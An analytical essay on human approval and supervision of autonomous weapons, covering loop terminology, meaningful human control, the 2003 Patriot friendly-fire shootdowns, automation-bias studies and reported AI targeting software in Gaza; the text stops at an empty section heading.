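# Human Approval and Human Supervision of Autonomous Weapons, and Whether Armed Groups Would Respect Such Limits

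## What it means to be in, on or out of the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since the early 2010s, governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over how much of an attack a machine may carry out alone, and they usually describe the human role with three phrases. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves that attack. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and attacks targets after activation, and nobody can approve or stop the attack. An in-the-loop weapon is therefore not autonomous, however much software it carries, while the other two kinds are.

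States have done most of the arguing about these limits, but insurgents and terrorist organisations also fly armed drones. A limit that only regular armies observed would leave part of the problem unsolved.

### The steps of an attack

The loop is the sequence in which a person or machine finds an object, identifies it, decides to strike it, strikes, and assesses the result. For targets not planned in advance, US doctrine uses six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), as the Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli notes in *The End of the Loop* (2026). The five steps are enough to show where a person is involved.

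An armed drone might circle over a road to look for trucks that carry rocket launchers. British military doctrine described a similar case in 2011, in a passage reproduced in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law. In that passage, an unmanned aircraft searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. The doctrine added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The airframe, camera, recognition software and missile can therefore stay the same whether a person is in, on or out of the loop.

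When a human is in the loop, the weapon attacks a target only after a person approves the attack. For example, a drone's software labels a truck in the camera image as a launcher. The drone then waits while an operator checks the image and the surroundings and approves or refuses the attack. After approval, the missile may steer itself to the truck and the operator may be unable to call it back, but a person has decided to attack that particular truck. Afterwards, the operator studies the pictures to see what the missile hit.

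When the operator is on the loop, the software finds and identifies the truck as before, but also selects it and launches the attack. A supervisor sees the truck on her screen with a warning that an attack is coming. If she recognises it as a cattle lorry, she can stop the attack within the override time, which is the time a supervisor has to notice, judge and stop an attack before stopping it becomes impossible. If the drone gives ten seconds' warning and nobody can divert the missile after launch, she has only ten seconds, or less if two trucks appear at once.

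With a human out of the loop, people make all their decisions about the strike before the drone reaches the road. A commander sets the area, the type of target and perhaps a time limit, then launches the drone. If a bus full of civilians has parked beside the launcher since the commander last saw the road, nobody can stop the strike. A person may assess the damage later if the drone sends back any information.

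If the operator does nothing, because she is distracted or jamming has cut the radio link, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. When a supervised drone keeps attacking after losing its link, its operator is out of the loop from that point, so the label can describe part of a mission as well as a machine.

### Where the terms come from

The term "loop" was used in control engineering before the debate over autonomous weapons. There it means the cycle in which a system measures something, acts on it and measures again. DiNapoli traces the idea of a human in the loop to a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Many soldiers now associate the term with a different loop, the "observe, orient, decide, act" cycle of the fighter pilot John Boyd.

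Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gave campaigners and diplomats the three-way division. The report presented the division as already in common use and quoted a US Air Force forecast that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of in it. It defined in-the-loop weapons as those that select targets and deliver force only with a human command, on-the-loop weapons as those that do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons as those that do so without any human input or interaction.

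Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which used its own terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the two sets of terms.

| Arrangement | US category | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects or approves the target | No attack |
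| On the loop | Human-supervised autonomous ("operator-supervised" since 2023) | Watches, and can stop the attack | The attack goes ahead |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Activates the weapon | The attack goes ahead |

The US categories do not exactly match the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. The US category "autonomous" includes supervised weapons, so an American official and a campaigner can use the word for different sets of weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, so one approval can cover a whole column of trucks.

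*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz 2015), an early paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, separates three things that people mean by autonomy: the machine's relation to the person who commands it, its complexity, and the task it performs. The loop terms concern only the first. A toaster and a landmine are both out of the loop once activated, and both work by a simple mechanical switch, but the landmine is a weapon because of its task. Scharre and Horowitz therefore consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying the task.

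Scharre and Horowitz treat selecting and engaging specific targets as the task that matters, which lets them distinguish between similar weapons. The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both home in on enemy radars. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so the crew must already know which radar they are shooting at, or they waste the missile. A Harpy can fly over a wide area for at least 2.7 hours, and the people who launch it do not know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one. It may be impossible to recall either weapon, but a person chooses the HARM's specific target, whereas the people launching a Harpy choose only a class of targets and a region. The Harpy's sensor need not be more sophisticated than the HARM's, so Scharre and Horowitz consider how a force uses a weapon as well as how engineers built it.

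### Objections to the vocabulary

DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to stop using the term "loop". His first objection is that it is unclear which loop is meant. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The US Air Force is developing unmanned aircraft that will fly beside a piloted fighter whose pilot "calls plays" for them, and observers already disagree about whether giving such an order counts as being in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary-general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. The judge and author James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine, and his standard would include a commander who sends out a drone and then leaves it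 unsupervised.

People also exercise control long before launch, but the idea of a loop draws attention away from these people. Engineers decide what the drone's software will count as a launcher, testers decide whether it works in rain, and the commander decides how much road it may search. DiNapoli's cautionary example is the US destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. An inquiry into a drone strike could make the same mistake by looking no further than the operator who pressed the button.

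The line between "on" and "out of" the loop looks like a matter of degree. *Losing Humanity* classes weapons as "fully autonomous" even with a human on the loop, if that person's supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of it. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector. A commander can switch the gun off, but the entry says this does not put the commander on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself and a human reacts so much more slowly. The entry itself blurs the categories, though, by equating "on the loop" with "semi-autonomous", the Pentagon's term for weapons with a human in the loop.

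DiNapoli's remaining objection, that the phrases set no standard for what the human does, seems to me the most damaging for anyone who wants to write a rule. An operator who is half asleep, or who presses "approve" whenever a light comes on, still counts as being in the loop. DiNapoli draws on the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who list nine roles that a human in the loop may play, including correcting the machine's errors and being a "warm body" whose job the rule protects.

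Naming the task, as Scharre and Horowitz do, largely resolves the complaint about which loop is meant. If the task is selecting a specific target, the programmer is outside the loop, since she never chose this truck, and a pilot who calls a play is inside it only if he picks the aircraft that his wingman will shoot at. Control before launch is real, and may protect civilians more than a hurried glance at a screen, but it cannot spare the one truck that turns out to be a cattle lorry. The line between on and out of the loop is blurred, and the only way to tell which side a weapon falls on is to compare the time available for an override with the time a person needs to understand what she is seeing. The line between in and on the loop is sharp, because a weapon with a person in the loop attacks only if that person acts, while one with a person on the loop attacks unless that person stops it.

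The terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" describe how the weapon works, not whether the person involved exercised any judgement. An outsider can sometimes establish how the weapon works from the wreckage, the manual or the software.

### Meaningful human control

The main alternative starts from human judgement. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control". Article 36's 2013 paper replied to the British government, which had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, while its doctrine held that an aircraft that fired based on its own sensor data could be lawful. Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some parameters of a mission, so "human control" without further definition excludes nothing.

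The paper set three requirements for each individual attack. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested this object, and the likely effects of the weapon. Second, a human must start the attack with a positive action. Third, those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but control is no longer meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a new assessment.

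Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, built the idea out for diplomats. Heather Roff is an American scholar of military ethics and Richard Moyes heads Article 36. They began from two premises: that most people find a machine applying force with no human control at all unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue without understanding the situation is not in control in any real sense. From there they arrived at four elements:

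- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
- timely human action, and a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They spread these over three periods, before, during and after the fighting, which answers the objection about control before launch. They also acknowledged that where to draw the line is a political choice. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system could intervene instead of a human.

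DiNapoli compares four definitions of meaningful human control and finds that three require some ability to intervene in an attack under way. The strictest, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban, requires full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Scharre and Horowitz's 2015 definition requires informed, conscious decisions, enough information to judge the attack lawful, and proper testing and training, but no means of intervening. An out-of-the-loop drone sent for twenty minutes over a stretch of sea where only warships sail might meet their definition, but it fails the committee's. DiNapoli considers control generally meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes.

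Roff, who helped develop the concept of meaningful human control, criticised how it had been understood in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for CERL, a centre on ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania. She complained that delegates had mistaken a set of processes and rules for a demand that somebody physically control the weapon. She noted that nobody controls an arrow after its release, and called the loop "an unhelpful conceptual construct". By her account, Moyes, who also helped develop meaningful human control, had privately described it as a political concept meant to bring states to the negotiating table. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue from a military perspective in *Meaningful Human Command* that the concept presumes micro-management of fairly simple machines. They would have commanders give robots an intent, limits and a level of acceptable risk, much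 as commanders do with subordinate officers. They also note that the UN expert group has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

"Meaningful human control" describes what people want from a rule better than "a human in the loop" does, but it is harder to check. If a drone operator approves forty trucks an hour as targets, relying only on the software's identification, there is a human in the loop but no meaningful control. To show that control was missing, an investigator would need to know what the operator saw, how long she looked and what her training had taught her about the software's mistakes. Few armies publish that information, and insurgent groups are unlikely to.

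### Software that recommends and weapons that fire

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire. Somebody else carries out the strike, often with an ordinary bomb or shell. DiNapoli describes three such tools that the US Army tried out in 2020. TITAN gathers data from many sensors, Prometheus recognises threats in the data and produces coordinates, and FIRESTORM pairs each target with a weapon. None of the three is a weapon, so the US directive on autonomous weapons does not govern them, although together they do much of the work that precedes a decision to fire.

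Whether a drone that strikes a truck is acting autonomously depends on how the truck became a target. If an analyst's software put the truck on a list in the morning and an operator approves the strike in the afternoon, a human is in the loop and the weapon is not autonomous. The software may still have determined the outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, affects people who approve recommendations as well as people who supervise a gun. Hepworth and colleagues add that software can influence a commander without recommending anything, through the way it presents information, though every other piece of information he receives also influences him.

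### Armed groups and the question of the forecast

An armed group is an organised force that is not part of a state. Three kinds matter here, each with different things to lose. Insurgents who govern territory collect taxes, run courts and often want foreign governments to treat them as a future state, so they can benefit from a reputation for restraint. Groups supplied by a state depend on a patron for missiles, drones or parts, and the patron's choices may determine what their weapons can do. Terrorist organisations deliberately attack civilians to frighten a wider public, so a rule designed to spare civilians obstructs their method. These kinds overlap. The Islamic State ran cities in Iraq and Syria while it organised massacres abroad, and the Houthis govern Yemen's capital and receive Iranian weapons.

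*Losing Humanity* and its companion review were mainly about states. Fully autonomous weapons hardly existed in 2013, but in the review Human Rights Watch also warned that once they were in circulation, "rogue actors" could buy them or copy technology obtained through trade or capture.

As of late 2026, no treaty requires a human in or on the loop. States have discussed the matter for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, without agreeing on a binding rule. International humanitarian law, which limits how war is fought and obliges the parties to spare civilians and take precautions, binds armed groups in a civil war but has no explicit rule on who must approve a machine's attack. Any judgment about whether armed groups would respect a rule on human control is therefore a forecast, based on how they have treated other limits and what they would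 gain from autonomy.

The most informative evidence for the forecast comes from groups that keep a person in the loop even though they could let a drone choose its own target and would gain by doing so. A group that steers every drone by hand because it has nothing better gives up nothing by complying, so its conduct reveals little about whether it would follow the rule if it had an alternative.

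## Air defence: decades of supervised automatic fire

Navies and armies have used weapons with a human on the loop since about 1980, mostly to shoot down missiles. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided, rapid-firing gun that is a warship's last defence against anti-ship missiles, and a land version protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. The radar finds an approaching object, the computer uses the object's speed and course to work out whether it threatens the ship, and in automatic mode the gun fires unless a sailor stops it. Patriot, which the US Army has fielded since 1984, uses a ground radar and guided missiles to defend a much larger area against aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles.

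A Patriot crew can work in the loop, using semi-automatic mode, or on the loop, using automatic mode. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley (2017) describes the two modes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years' experience with the system, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the Army.

### The arithmetic of override time

The time a supervisor has to override the system depends mainly on how far away the radar first detects the target and how fast the target approaches. A sea-skimming missile stays below the horizon until it is close. If the radar detects one at 15 km, flying at 300 metres per second (a little under the speed of sound), it reaches the ship in 50 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in about 17 seconds.

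The crew cannot use all of that time, because the gun has to destroy the missile before it arrives. Suppose the gun must open fire when the missile is 1.5 km away, and an operator needs three seconds to notice the warning, ten to judge it and two to act. The ten seconds match the longer of two time limits people were given to identify an aircraft in a picture in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The other figures are rough assumptions.

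| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from 15 km to the ship | 50 s | 17 s |
| Time until the gun must fire | 45 s | 15 s |
| Time to notice, judge and act | 15 s | 15 s |
| Time to spare | 30 s | None |

One operator could therefore approve fire against a single slow missile with 30 seconds to spare, but any hesitation against a fast one would be fatal. If four slow missiles arrived together, judging them one after another would take her 60 seconds, and she would have only 45.

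A supervisor who only has a veto has the same few seconds to decide, but a late decision harms different people. An operator who hesitates lets the missile hit the ship if the gun needs approval, but if the gun fires by itself, he lets it shoot at whatever the radar has found, which may be a friendly helicopter. A captain who expects missiles and knows where his own aircraft are has good reason to accept the risk of automatic fire. Hawley, who is otherwise sceptical of automatic fire, likewise argues that operators who insisted on handling each engagement in a large ballistic-missile attack would be overwhelmed. He also counts too little trust in the automation as a failure of supervision.

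### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's task was simpler because it was built to intercept Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. Hawley took part in early studies that found Patriot's software too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army first instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too quick and complicated for semi-automatic mode, and the Army ended the war confident in automatic mode.

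In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Both crew members were killed. According to the British inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. Patriot's computer had applied very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them.

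The crew's main check was identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. A simpler, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider airspace. The inquiry listed this "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, by which it meant that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own targets.

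The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, reports that three minutes passed between the system classifying the Tornado as a missile and the aircraft's destruction, including the interceptor's flight. Even one minute is long compared with the time calculated for the ship's gun. The crew spent that minute on checks that could not reveal the mistake. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

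Many accounts overstate how certain it is that this was supervised automatic fire. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew "launched the missile", but did not state the mode. Hawley attributes both of that year's shootdowns to automatic mode. Either way, the crew knew about the engagement and had time to prevent it. US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

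The safeguards for aircraft did not protect the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as a missile. Crews could not engage an unidentified aircraft in a flight corridor even if its IFF had failed, a Patriot battery commander told FlightGlobal in *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This in effect restored human approval, because no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

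The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war, on the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Two of the jets were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when one battery reported an Iraqi missile. The command centre also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front detected it too and concluded that the battery was the target. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. Patriot interceptors then destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

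There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If so, the second battery's report, the one check that seemed to work, made the error more convincing. It was not independent confirmation, because the same fault could have affected both batteries.

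By Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. He did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. Its interceptor, which has its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. The Post reported instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version explains more about how the launch happened, and he worked on the Army's review of the shootdowns, but he had been warning against automatic mode since 1992 and had a view to defend. If he is right, the launcher fired without a human decision, even though commanders had arranged the launchers specifically to require one.

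Neither account gives the time available in seconds. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as probable. Including the two friendly aircraft, Patriot engaged eleven targets, and nearly a fifth of those engagements killed friendly aircrew. In a third friendly-fire incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

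The board pointed to the volume of air traffic. About 60 Patriot units were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With so many aircraft and so few missiles, even a small error rate is dangerous. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. An operator who had seen the software classify thousands of tracks correctly would have no sense of how often its alarms were false.

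The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, a design suited to heavy missile attacks but not to the conditions the batteries faced. It also found that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as exercises had shown, and that batteries received too little information from other radars. It recommended more operator control, better links between systems and safe return corridors for aircraft.

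More operator control also has risks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against an attack.

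Hawley puts much of the blame on preparation. After 1991 the Army reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training, on the common assumption that a more automatic system needs less skilled people. He thinks it needs more skilled ones, because an operator who steps in only when the software fails must understand how it works and recognise failures that she has rarely or never seen. Patriot training consisted largely of "rote drills", which taught crews procedures but gave them little practice in doubting a track. Hawley concluded that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. By 2017 the Army had begun to teach crews to question the system's classifications, but it had not lengthened training substantially, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Similar errors still appeared in tests whenever events departed from the script.

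*Machine Failing* traces the errors further back, to contractors who showed their designs to operators only when it was too late to change them. The British inquiry gives this view some support, because it described the crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained". Longer training of the same kind would not have saved the aircraft, but training in the particular threats Iraq posed, or narrower criteria in the software, might have.

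### When people made the decision

A person's approval does not remove the danger of attacking the wrong target. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* in the Strait of Hormuz mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system could automate everything from tracking to firing, but the crew judged the aircraft hostile and decided to fire.

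The crew had four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, several times what a Patriot crew had in 2003. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, as a passenger jet would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

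Details in *Machine Failing* cast doubt on that diagnosis. The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out during combat by comparing altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully for a climb-or-descent indicator in the 1970s. One reconstruction adds that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. If so, crew members who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which would mean they had not rejected the machine's output.

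The *Vincennes* crew misread correct data, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait believed an incorrect label. Both crews thought they were under attack, and neither had a display that made the contrary evidence easy to see. Giving the Patriot crew four minutes, or an "approve" button, would not by itself have changed either of those things.

### Automation bias and the wandering mind

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine has given no alarm.

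The bias is hard to separate from loss of attention. The general who asked for Hawley's review described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. When it does happen, they have to use some of the time available for an override to work out what the system has been doing. Better software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies, presumably because they have so little reason to check it.

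Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to measure how readily people defer to a machine. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, gave a recommendation that could be wrong, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described some of these advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

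Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a little, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand AI. Participants also deferred more when the aircraft were harder to identify, and less when they had done well during practice.

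Participants could change their answers without being biased. In the practice rounds, they chose correctly 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and somebody who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of who defers to a machine than of who defers too much.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the survey in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the original. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of rounds with advice, against 23 per cent for the civilians. The paper also gives a lower pair of rates, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, with a similar relative gap. Cadets were almost twice as likely to switch when the adviser, human or AI, was well tested as when it was still in testing. How well the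 adviser had been tested made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

That is encouraging, but the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. People who do well in practice defer less anyway, so some of the gap may come from skill at recognising aircraft rather than attitudes to AI. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

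Participants in both experiments could probably exercise their own judgement more easily than a Patriot crew can. They gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas a Patriot crew sees a track already labelled "missile". The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for boredom to set in, and the advice was often wrong, which gave participants reason to stay alert. A test closer to air defence would put trained crews on a long watch with software that is almost always right, then show them one track falsely labelled as a missile.

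### How far the air-defence record supports supervision

Decades of experience with Phalanx and Patriot seem to be the best available evidence that people can safely supervise automatic weapons, and US policy makes an exception for such defensive systems. The conditions are unusually favourable, because these weapons defend a ship, a base or a limited area, mostly against missiles and shells, which carry no people. Their crews also often know what normally moves around them.

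Phalanx comes closest to meeting those conditions. It fires only at short range, and on the open sea few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at missile speed. Patriot met the conditions far less well in 2003. Its missiles reached far into airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the battery in Kuwait had neither its own communications equipment nor training specific to Iraq. The battery was supposed to shoot at missiles, but limiting the type of target protects people only if the software can recognise that type.

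The nine interceptions of 2003 show that the automation could hit ballistic missiles, but they don't show that supervision worked. Evidence of that would be a count of wrong engagements that supervisors noticed and stopped in time, and armies seldom publish such counts. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, which could reflect alert crews or luck.

Misidentification also happens on modern warships. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely, as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. This was friendly fire whether a person or a computer chose the target.

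The most promising remedies from 2003 take effect before anyone has to veto an attack. They include narrower criteria for what counts as a missile, return corridors that keep friendly aircraft away from the batteries, and an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off. All depend on knowing in advance who will be in the area. A commander who sends a drone to search a road for rocket launchers usually lacks that knowledge, and the vehicles it finds will have people in them. If the software mislabelled a vehicle, the drone's supervisor would have to find the evidence of the error, which the battery's crew in Kuwait could not do in a minute.

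## AI target lists in Gaza: human approval in a few seconds

The war in Gaza began after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Israel's military used software to help decide which buildings and people to bomb. An Israeli intelligence officer says he took 20 seconds to judge a person on a target list, compared with the minute or so that the Patriot crew in Kuwait had to judge one track.

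The programs are decision-support systems. Officers approve the strikes before aircrews drop the bombs, so a human is in the loop, but people disagree about how much the officers actually decide.

### People, buildings and alerts

Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, a left-leaning Israeli outlet, and its sister publication, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) is based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. It describes the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a program that recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described Lavender, which rates people, and "Where's Daddy?", which alerts officers when a person they are tracking comes home.

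The officers said Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be an active fighter for Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Engineers trained the software on data about known members, and it then looked for the same features in everyone else. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

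Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, identifies the method as "positive-unlabeled learning" in the netzpolitik.org interview *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026). The method suits cases where the trainers have confirmed examples of only one class. Here they had known militants but no list of confirmed civilians. That makes false alarms hard to count, because a man with a high score and no label could be a civilian or an undiscovered fighter.

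A 2021 book, which +972 Magazine attributes to the commander of Israeli intelligence unit 8200, gives examples of features that could raise a rating. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People fleeing bombardment also change phones and move house, so this behaviour is weaker evidence in wartime than it was when analysts collected the training data.

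A mistake could pass through every step the officers described. Suppose a Hamas fighter gives his phone to his brother, a baker. The phone's call record pushes the baker's rating above the threshold, and Lavender marks him. An officer listens for a few seconds, hears a man's voice and passes the target. Another officer adds the baker to the tracking list. When the phone enters the family home that night, "Where's Daddy?" sends an alert, and a targeting officer marks the house. The army compares the number of civilians it expects to kill with the limit then in force, and an aircraft bombs the house. Several people have made decisions, but none of them has checked whether the baker belongs to Hamas. An officer whom the journalists call B. said that phones passed to a relative or a stranger caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

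### What the military confirms and denies

The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses the Gospel. In November 2023 its spokesman said that the program uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and a senior intelligence official claimed that it allowed precise strikes with little harm to civilians.

The Israeli military (IDF) takes a different position on Lavender. In an April 2024 statement to The Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The IDF also denied using AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

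*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) also calls Lavender essentially a database, but one that ranks people by a risk score, so the label does little to settle the dispute. The more important question is whether the IDF uses systems that predict who is a militant. The IDF denies it, but an Israeli officer's own lecture is evidence against that denial. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the army had first used the system in May 2021. He also insisted that people made the final decisions. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides. The colonel did not name Lavender, so the IDF could answer that he meant something else, but he described an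 Israeli system that makes the kind of prediction the IDF says none of its systems make.

In its statement, the IDF does not mention "Where's Daddy?" but "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. The account of the home alerts therefore depends on the anonymous officers.

By 2026 there was more testimony, but little independent evidence. Wood and colleagues noted in February that information on Lavender still came mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rehak argued in a legal paper in June that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. In September the documentary *Naza*, by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, presented further accounts by soldiers. Woodcock told netzpolitik.org that the Israeli military describes Lavender as an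 advanced system for tracking down and targeting militants, which is not how the IDF described it to The Guardian.

### Three figures and what follows from them

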